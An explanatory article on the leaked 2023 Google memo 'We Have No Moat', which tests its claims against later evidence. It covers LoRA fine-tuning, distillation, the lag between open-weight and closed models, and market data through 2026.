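# "We Have No Moat": the leaked Google memo on open-source AI

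## What did the memo argue, and where did it come from?

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google memo written in April 2023 by Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could hold a lasting lead in artificial intelligence over the many people building on freely available models. The memo became public on 4 May 2023, and its title is now shorthand for the view that AI companies have little to protect them from cheap or free competition.

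### Publication and first reactions

Sernau posted the text on an internal Google system in early April. Love, Metz and Alba (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *‘We have no secret sauce’* that, according to a person familiar with the matter, Google employees had shared it thousands of times. An anonymous user then posted it on a public Discord server and gave permission to republish it. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* in the newsletter of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. They verified that it was authentic, and changed only the formatting and removed links to internal pages. They disagreed with the memo, as did the other researchers they had asked. Bloomberg's reporters named Sernau as its author the day after the newsletter published it.

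The published text probably differs slightly from the one Sernau first posted in early April. It ends with a timeline whose last entry is 15 April, so he presumably kept revising it.

Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg, and Google's spokesperson did not comment on the content. Some readers outside the company were enthusiastic. In *Leaked Google document* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of publication that he thought the memo looked real, and that its analysis would stand even if it were not. Google's most senior response came in July from Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI division, Google DeepMind, in The Verge's podcast interview *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle* (2023). Hassabis thought the memo was real. He had not read it in detail but disagreed with its conclusions, and he argued that Google and DeepMind were worth betting on because of the breakthroughs they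 had made over the previous decade. This does not fully answer Sernau's argument that breakthroughs would no longer stay inside the firm that made them. Hassabis also worried that people who could never build a powerful system themselves might take a freely available one and alter it for malicious purposes.

### Some terms

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. A "13B" model has about 13 billion of them. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model. Developers produce the weights in stages, starting with pretraining on very large amounts of text, which is usually the most expensive stage. Fine-tuning then trains the model further to adapt it to a task or a style, such as answering questions politely.

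An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, only through its owner's service. Sernau used "open source" loosely to mean freely available models and the people building on them. Strictly, the term also requires a free licence and the release of more than the weights. A moat is an advantage that keeps rivals from competing away a firm's profits. Fortune (2023) traced the metaphor to the investor Warren Buffett, who compared successful businesses to castles.

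### Seven weeks in the spring of 2023

Sernau took most of his evidence from the seven weeks after 24 February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13B version outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, and that the 65B version was competitive with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Meta had trained the models only on public data. CyberScoop reported that Meta released the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers it approved case by case. About a week after the announcement, on 3 March, the files appeared on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

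Outsiders now had a capable pretrained model without any fine-tuning for instructions or conversation. They first made it run on ordinary machines. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that stored each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, a technique called 4-bit quantization. This shrank the 7B model to 4 gigabytes and the 13B model to just under 8. Willison had both running on his laptop by the next morning, as he described in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). He noted that a model like GPT-3 usually needed several data-centre chips costing more than $8,000 each. By 13 March other people had LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and on a Pixel 6 phone. The phone took 26 seconds to produce each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A few weeks later, Sernau put the speed on a Pixel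 6 at 5 tokens per second.

Also on 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply LLaMA could be taught to follow instructions. The Stanford team started with 175 human-written examples and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more, with answers, for under $500. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on these for three hours on eight data-centre chips, for under $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. Sernau thought a spin-off by Eric Wang mattered more than Alpaca itself. Wang's code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Alpaca-LoRA*, did the same kind of training within hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers.

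Vicuna followed on 30 March. A team from five universities fine-tuned the 13B model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), reported that training cost about $300 and that the model reached over 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley described in *Koala* (2023) how they fine-tuned LLaMA on dialogue from the web. By 15 April, human raters had placed both Koala and Open Assistant, another free chatbot, close to ChatGPT.

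Sernau got some dates wrong. He listed Vicuna under 19 March, and in a chart he adapted from its announcement, he marked the gap between Alpaca and Vicuna as one week, when it was 17 days. The errors make his case look slightly stronger but hardly change it, since 17 days is also very fast.

The prices matter more, because they cover only the last step, fine-tuning. According to a table in the Vicuna announcement, pretraining LLaMA's 13B model took 135,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Fine-tuning Vicuna took eight chips one day, or 192 GPU-hours, about 700 times less. For Alpaca, the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning is about 3,400. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He was comparing the price of a fine-tuning run with what looks like the price of building a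 giant model. Meta had already paid for the pretraining. Much of the fine-tuning data came from OpenAI's models, so this was also distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Taori and colleagues openly acknowledged relying on both Meta and OpenAI, and thanked them.

Sernau's answer to the first of these points was that the community no longer depended on LLaMA, because Cerebras, a chip company, had released models on 28 March that it had trained from scratch. The community still depended, however, on some company being willing to pay for pretraining and give away the result.

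### How LoRA works

Sernau thought that Google was neglecting one technique in particular, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had developed at Microsoft. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and trains only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

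W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. r caps the rank of the correction, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix's output. B starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. After training, one can add BA to W permanently, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the width of LLaMA's 7B model, has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 correction to it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. This width and rank are ordinary; *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses both in an illustration.

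Sernau wrote of a reduction by a factor of up to several thousand. Lowering the rank, starting from a wider matrix, or adapting only some of the matrices in each layer can raise the factor from 256 to that level.

| What LoRA adapts | Rank | Numbers to train | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 8 | 65,536 | 256 times |
| The same matrix | 1 | 8,192 | 2,048 times |
| One 12,288 × 12,288 matrix (the width of GPT-3) | 2 | 49,152 | 3,072 times |
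| LLaMA 7B, two matrices in each layer | 8 | 4.2 million | about 1,600 times |
| LLaMA 7B, four matrices in each layer | 16 | 16.8 million | about 400 times |
| GPT-3, two matrices in each layer | 4 | 18.9 million | about 9,300 times |

The GPT-3 figure agrees with the roughly 10,000-fold reduction in saved file size that Hu and colleagues reported. The version Wang trained on 26 March used settings that give a reduction of about 400-fold. A reduction of several thousand-fold was therefore possible, but the best-known LLaMA project of that spring was not using the settings for it.

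LoRA trains several thousand times fewer numbers, but it doesn't reduce the computation by the same factor, because the computer must still pass every example through the whole model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, about a third as much, and trained 25% faster. The memory saving let Wang's code fit on one home graphics card. But the low prices in Sernau's timeline owe more to the small amount of data in a fine-tuning run than to LoRA, which neither the Alpaca team nor the Vicuna team reported using.

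LoRA made adapted models easy to share. Storing a hundred versions of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes with full fine-tuning and 354 gigabytes with LoRA, since the versions share one base. Sernau concluded that people could legally pass around the small add-ons without the original weights, and so without Meta's licence, although an add-on only works for someone who also has LLaMA. The Stanford team took a stricter view of their own model, which was fully fine-tuned, and held that it inherited the ban on commercial use.

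Hu and colleagues found little or no loss in quality in their tests. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning of GPT-3 on three datasets. When turning questions into database queries, for example, it reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. Even rank 1 did about as well as rank 64 on that task. They did not expect such a low rank to work for every task. If a task were in a different language from the one used in pretraining, for instance, retraining the entire model could certainly do better.

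### Do the improvements stack?

Sernau argued that such small corrections need not limit how much a model can learn, because fine-tunings are "stackable". One person can add instruction-following, another dialogue, and a third tool use. Although each correction has a low rank, their sum can have a higher one, so a community could keep a model up to date without ever doing a full training run.

The mathematics is right. The sum of k corrections of rank r has a rank of at most k × r, so 512 corrections of rank 8 could reach 4,096, the full rank of the matrix in the example. Those corrections would contain 33.6 million trained numbers, twice as many as the matrix itself. But rank measures only how many independent directions a change covers, not whether the change is any good. Two corrections can each help on their own task but interfere when added together. In the extreme case, one is the exact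 negative of the other and the sum is zero. Training the corrections one after another avoids adding them blindly, but the later training can still damage what the model learned earlier.

Sernau showed that stacking LoRA modules could in principle change a model as thoroughly as full fine-tuning does. Whether the benefits add up has to be tested, and his only evidence was the quick succession of new models. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, treat methods for mixing several LoRA modules as one of the field's main branches, which suggests that simply adding them isn't enough.

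### The argument step by step

Sernau did not lay out his case as a proof, but the text that Patel and Ahmad published contains these premises:

1. Outsiders have a capable pretrained model, and more such models will come.
2. Fine-tuning one costs about $100 and takes less than a day, so almost anyone with an idea can try it.
3. The improvements accumulate, whereas a firm that retrains a giant model from scratch throws them away.
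4. Small, carefully chosen datasets can do the work of much larger ones, and the good ones are free.
5. Google cannot keep its methods secret, because its researchers keep leaving for other companies, and institutions around the world can explore more ideas than it can.
6. Free models come without restrictions on use, and their quality is already close to that of closed models.

He drew four conclusions from them, and events since 2023 can test each one:

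7. Small models that people improve quickly will beat giant ones. (From 1 to 4.)
8. Open source will eclipse Google and OpenAI unless they change their stance towards it. (From 5 and 7.)
9. People will not pay for a restricted model. (From 6 and 8.)
10. A company's control over how people use its models "is a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose can pick a free model instead. (From 6.)

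Sernau cited image generation as a precedent. Stable Diffusion, an open model released in August 2022, had attracted product integrations, marketplaces and user interfaces that OpenAI's closed DALL-E never had, and he thought DALL-E had become increasingly irrelevant. Despite the memo's confident title, he wrote that it remained to be seen whether language models would go the same way.

Some of the four conclusions could be true even if others are false. Open models might catch up with closed ones even if small models lost to large ones, because a rich company could pretrain a giant model and give it away. Sernau limited his claim about payment to cases where the free alternative is "comparable in quality", and a modest gap in quality could be worth a great deal to some customers. The claim about control applies only to abilities that free models already have. An owner who restricts a dangerous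 ability has real control over it until a free model has it too.

### What Sernau wanted Google to do

He advised Google to join the open-source effort. It should publish the weights of small versions of ULM, one of its language models, and accept losing some control over them. It should also make its models easier for other companies to connect to their products, and stop treating small models as an afterthought. Before training a new model from scratch for each idea, Google should consider whether it needed one. If it did, it should use distillation to preserve as much as possible of what the old model could do.

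This argument rested on a commercial idea about owning the ecosystem. Sernau considered Meta the one clear winner of the spring, although it had not meant to release LLaMA to everyone. Outsiders were building on Meta's architecture, and Meta could put their improvements straight into its products, which amounted to "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Google had done something similar by giving away its Chrome browser and Android phone system while staying at the centre of what others built on them. That position is itself a kind of moat, so Sernau's claim that Google had none is best read as a claim about the models. He advised giving some of them away to gain an advantage elsewhere.

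## Did open models catch up with closed ones?

Sernau believed free models were already close to ChatGPT because of ratings of three of them, Vicuna, Koala and Open Assistant. Those ratings mostly measured how good an answer looked, and the free models of 2023 were further behind than he thought. Open-weight models have since come within months of the frontier, the highest level of capability of any publicly available model. This happened mainly because companies trained very large models and gave away the weights.

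### The ratings of 2023

The claim that Vicuna had "90% of ChatGPT's quality" came from a test of 80 questions in eight categories. GPT-4 marked each answer out of ten, and Vicuna got 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as highly as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. A ratio of total marks makes a gap look small because weak answers also earn marks. LLaMA without fine-tuning got 513. The marks also depended on which models were compared, and Vicuna got 704 points on the same questions when GPT-4 compared it with Alpaca. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. Sernau also called the method suspect.

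He gave more weight to Koala, because people had judged it. Geng and colleagues had about 100 crowd workers compare answers to 180 real user queries without knowing which model had written each answer. In more than half the cases, the raters preferred Koala or had no preference, so ties counted in Koala's favour. The team left out coding questions because crowd workers could not judge the answers reliably.

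Open Assistant learned from conversations written by over 13,000 volunteers. According to the memo that Patel and Ahmad published, people preferred it 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. Later tests of the project's models gave very uneven results. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reported that one model scored 1192 to ChatGPT's 1110 on an Elo rating, which ranks chatbots by head-to-head comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the same model scored 0.09, the best Open Assistant model in the comparison scored 0.20, and ChatGPT scored 0.72.

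### Style without knowledge

The Koala team had suspected that small models pick up the confident style of larger ones before they become as accurate. In May 2023 the same Berkeley group, with one more author, tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). The paper cited the leaked memo as an example of the growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage.

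"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT, most of it posted online by users. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. They rated roughly 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

The team also gave the models tests with known right answers, covering academic knowledge, factual questions and programming. Training on the broad set of conversations did not improve scores on any of these tests, and sometimes lowered them. Training worked much better with a narrower dataset of about 6,000 short questions and answers, which ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

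| Model | Fine-tuning data | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 |
| LLaMA 7B | questions in the style of the test | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| LLaMA 13B | questions in the style of the test | 27 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 |

The raters were impressed because the imitations looked right. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. In one example, about two machine learning methods, the imitation's answer had the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's mostly correct one but was completely wrong, which a crowd worker without expertise could easily miss.

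Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a small amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. This undercuts Sernau's argument that quick, cheap improvements would let small models overtake giant ones. But the team tried only simple methods and modest amounts of data, and thought a far larger and more varied dataset might do better.

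### Later tests of LoRA

Sernau hoped that LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning, would also let people keep a model up to date without a full training run. Biderman, Portes and colleagues tested something close to this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical text, once with LoRA and once by adjusting all the weights (full fine-tuning). On code, full fine-tuning raised the model's HumanEval score to 26.3%, while LoRA reached 22.4%, even with its rank set to 256 instead of the usual 8 to 64. LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. The gap was wider in mathematics, where full fine-tuning scored 29.3% and LoRA 20.3%.

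LoRA did better with the smaller datasets that teach a model to follow instructions, which is what most people used it for in 2023. On programming instructions, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at just under 50%, although rank 16 reached only about 36%. LoRA also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After the same kind of training, models trained with rank-64 LoRA averaged 51% on three tests of common sense and science, while fully fine-tuned models averaged 41%. This supports Sernau's idea of stacking improvements, since each new improvement would erase less of the earlier ones.

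Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, were more positive about LoRA in 2025. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing their work, reports that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. Training involves three calculations of similar size: running the model forwards, passing the error signal back through it, and working out how to change each weight. LoRA skips most of the last one, which saves about a third of the computation. The two findings are compatible if LoRA is good enough for adapting a model but falls short when there is a great deal to learn, most of all in pretraining.

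### Very large models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them at a time. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. It roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on mathematics and science, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

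The base model reportedly cost about $5.6 million to train. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, reportedly cost another $294,000. These costs are low for a model of this kind, but the figures come mostly from DeepSeek, leave out earlier research and test runs, and have attracted doubts. Even so, $5.6 million is more than 18,000 times what the Vicuna team spent on fine-tuning.

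Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on its Intelligence Index, a combined score for reasoning, coding and knowledge. Only Fable 5 beat it on a test of long office projects. But K3 produced text at less than half the speed of either rival, and it used about twice as many tokens on the index's tests as the median model.

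Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got closer still. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 53. No open-weight model had scored so well against its closed rivals before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models within a month.

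Sernau had pointed to what was possible with fewer than 20 billion weights. R1 is more than 30 times that size, and K3 is 140 times that size. Anyone can download K3, but hardly anyone can run it at home, because it would take up about 1.4 terabytes even with each weight stored in 4 bits. The LLaMA model that Willison ran on his laptop took up just under 8 gigabytes.

The companies behind these models had much less computing power than their closed rivals. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese open-model developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, R1 also took about a tenth of the computation that o1 did. A developer with less computing power can invent better methods, copy those of richer rivals, or train on their models' outputs.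 Epoch AI doubted that inventing or copying methods would do much to close the gap, since richer companies do both too and can run more experiments. It thought that training on rivals' outputs could make a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but probably not remove it.

### How much did distillation help?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Alpaca and Vicuna had used the same method on a much smaller scale. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected perhaps 100 billion tokens of text, over 600 times the most used in the 2023 Berkeley imitation study. Around 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to another model. The accusations do not contradict the Berkeley study, which found that broad imitation would need far more data or a stronger base model, because the Chinese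 companies could obtain both by 2026.

Compounding errors are a technical reason to doubt that distillation explains all of their progress. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would be under 10%. An imitator that is only slightly less reliable than its teacher at each step can therefore be much worse at long tasks. It could recover if it noticed its mistakes, but its training examples mostly show situations that the teacher got into, and the teacher makes fewer and different mistakes.

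Reinforcement learning deals with this more directly, because the model practises on its own attempts. Lambert (2026), who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thought in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that constant distillation explained much of how open models kept up, but was becoming less relevant as reinforcement learning grew. If he is right, open developers will need more computing power of their own, and cutting off their access to closed models will do less to hold them back.

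### How far behind are they?

The usual measure of the gap is the lag, or the time since a closed model first reached the level that the best open-weight model has now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a public closed model had scored at least as high.

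When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released. If open developers always started 64 days behind and released a new leader every 100 days, the average lag would be 114 days. The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. K3.1 Pro was only 52 days behind when Moonshot first offered it, but it remained a closed model for the next 12 days.

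Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Are Open Models Catching Up?* for SemiAnalysis, the firm that had published the memo. They divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In their account, the gap moves in cycles, as a closed developer makes a breakthrough and others then work out how it was done and catch up. They found that the time this takes roughly halves with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues count as the start of the era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools.

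The halving is not clear-cut, because GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests and open models took six months to pass it. Matching the first model of an era also doesn't mean matching the newest one. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released two successors.

The table sets these results beside Lambert's forecast and the findings listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

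| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general capability, average | about 3 months |
| Lambert | February 2026 | likely lag in the future | 6–9 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | time to match early agent models | 4.8–6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
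| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general capability, best open-weight model | 93 days |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Raschka's index put R1 130 days behind, exactly the time since OpenAI had released o1-preview. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 scored 12 points below OpenAI's model, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025. By these measures, DeepSeek took either four months or eight and a half to catch up. Scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its capability index in the first months of 2026, but the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 spanned 11 points, from 148 to 159.

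Public tests probably overstate how well open models perform. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. The lag had been growing since R1, although the analysis predates Kimi K3. Developers can train on public questions or similar tasks, and those with fewer customers to learn from may rely more on such tests. Part of the difference could also come from how the models are hosted. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, which do not always set them up perfectly. Still, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

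All of these measurements count from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the time its developer had it before then. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release, which would be 289 days after Anthropic finished training. Amazon must also have needed some time between training and release, so the lag between the two developers is somewhat smaller than that. If closed developers begin to keep their best models for themselves or a few customers, the lag measured from public releases could shrink even as open models fall further behind.

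### What became of small models

Sernau was closer to right about small models, allowing for some delay. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Epoch AI also found that developers of open-weight models had roughly tripled the training data per active weight each year since 2022. Recent models were trained on 20 times more data per weight than the 2022 Chinchilla study suggested was optimal for a given training budget. The improvement therefore did not come mainly from the small, hand-picked datasets that Sernau favoured. Using more data makes a model of a given size more expensive to pretrain, but the model is cheaper to run than a larger one of similar ability.

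Large models also helped through distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs. A 14-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 69.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 59.1% to R1's 71.5%. A 1.5-billion-weight version scored only 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on the science questions. Sernau had recommended that Google use distillation to preserve what a large model could do, and it preserved much of R1's ability down to about his limit of 20 billion weights.

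## Did free models take away the business of selling closed ones?

Sernau predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable in quality. By late 2026, open-weight models were processing most of the text on some platforms where developers choose between models, but most of the money still went to the owners of closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in nearly $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It is less clear whether they can turn this revenue into lasting profits.

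### Paying six times as much

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, treated the memo as the most famous statement of the view that AI is a commodity. They tested that view with data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to the companies hosting the models. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science and cost 15.66% as much. The average prices for that summer, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, give a figure closer to 12%.

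Open models are cheap largely because any company with enough chips can host them. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. The price gap is even wider between models of equal intelligence, where *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones.

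Some customers even paid more for a model that scored worse. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. To see how general this was, Nagle and Yue fitted an equation to the models' use in July 2025:

log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ (test scores) + β₃ (open or closed) + error

The estimates of β₃ ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1, which means open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with the same price and scores (e⁻¹·⁰ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻²·¹ ≈ 0.12). Some versions of the equation gave estimates too imprecise to exclude zero difference, and none of them shows what caused the gap.

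Nagle and Yue also simulated replacing each closed model with a cheaper, higher-scoring open one wherever one existed. The average price fell by about 70%. A drop of that size across the whole market would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025, though this total is very rough because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Customers may have been paying for reliability, a supplier they trusted, or abilities that the tests missed, and Nagle and Yue present the figure as the value customers implicitly put on such things.

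How much this counts against Sernau depends on what "comparable in quality" means. Judged by public test scores, free models were nearly comparable in 2025, and people still paid for closed ones. But later comparisons using private questions suggest that public tests overstate the quality of open models, in which case his condition had not yet been met.

### Volume moves, money mostly stays

Shares of traffic on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2026. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, estimated how much of it went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

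| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US labs (trillion tokens) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' volume grew nearly fortyfold in eighteen months. Almost all of their loss of share came in the last six months, when their volume nearly tripled and everyone else's grew almost sixteenfold. Everyone else's volume includes some closed models from smaller companies, so the 23% is not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80%. But most of it came from open models. In June 2026 the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1% of the OpenRouter volume that could be classified.

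Spending has shifted to open-weight models much less than token use has. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway and publishes estimates of customer spending based on list prices. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), open-weight models rose from 11% of tokens in April to 36% in July, when they accounted for 8.6% of spending. In August they accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). By these estimates, customers paid nearly eight times as much per token for closed models. By October the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026).

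Anthropic collected 65% of the spending on Vercel's gateway in July, with 30% of the tokens. Its average price per token was 4.4 times everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. Customers there can switch models by changing one line of code, so the difficulty of switching explains little of this, although careful customers would still have to check that their software worked with the new model. Vercel thought customers first decide how capable a model they need for a task, then look for a good price among models of that kind. For example, DeepSeek grew fastest in personal assistants, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending on coding agents. This fits the narrow version of Sernau's claim rather well, since customers moved to cheap models where those were good enough and kept paying for expensive ones elsewhere.

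Open-weight developers have begun to charge more too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 were the first to win a noticeable share of spending on the gateway at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token.

OpenRouter's figures leave out chatbot subscriptions, direct contracts with the labs, and models that people run on their own machines. Its users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably keener on open models than most. Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, recorded a lower open-weight share among its customers, but it rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). That share covers only the models that Databricks hosts itself.

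OpenRouter's figures also leave out a great deal of open-model use. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), Lambert reported that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day on versions customised by its customers. At that rate, its weekly total would be almost five times OpenRouter's for a week in July. Sernau had expected people to adapt free models to their own needs, and this evidence suggests that many businesses do. Lambert considers all the available measurements of open-model adoption very imprecise.

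### Revenue is not yet a moat

People will pay for closed models. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the second, according to *Edition 15* of a newsletter on the AI business (Patience, 2026). OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, The Information reported in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

A moat protects profits, though, and the evidence on profits is thinner. Anthropic told investors that it had an operating margin of 11%, on an adjusted basis that leaves out some costs. OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the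 end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

Spending by American businesses also grew more slowly that autumn. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate payments. In October, Ramp's customers spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than in September and 0.5% more on Anthropic's, while the average price of a token fell by 21%. About 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two labs' revenue in these records. Two customers accounted for around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so a lab could lose a lot of revenue if only a few customers switched.

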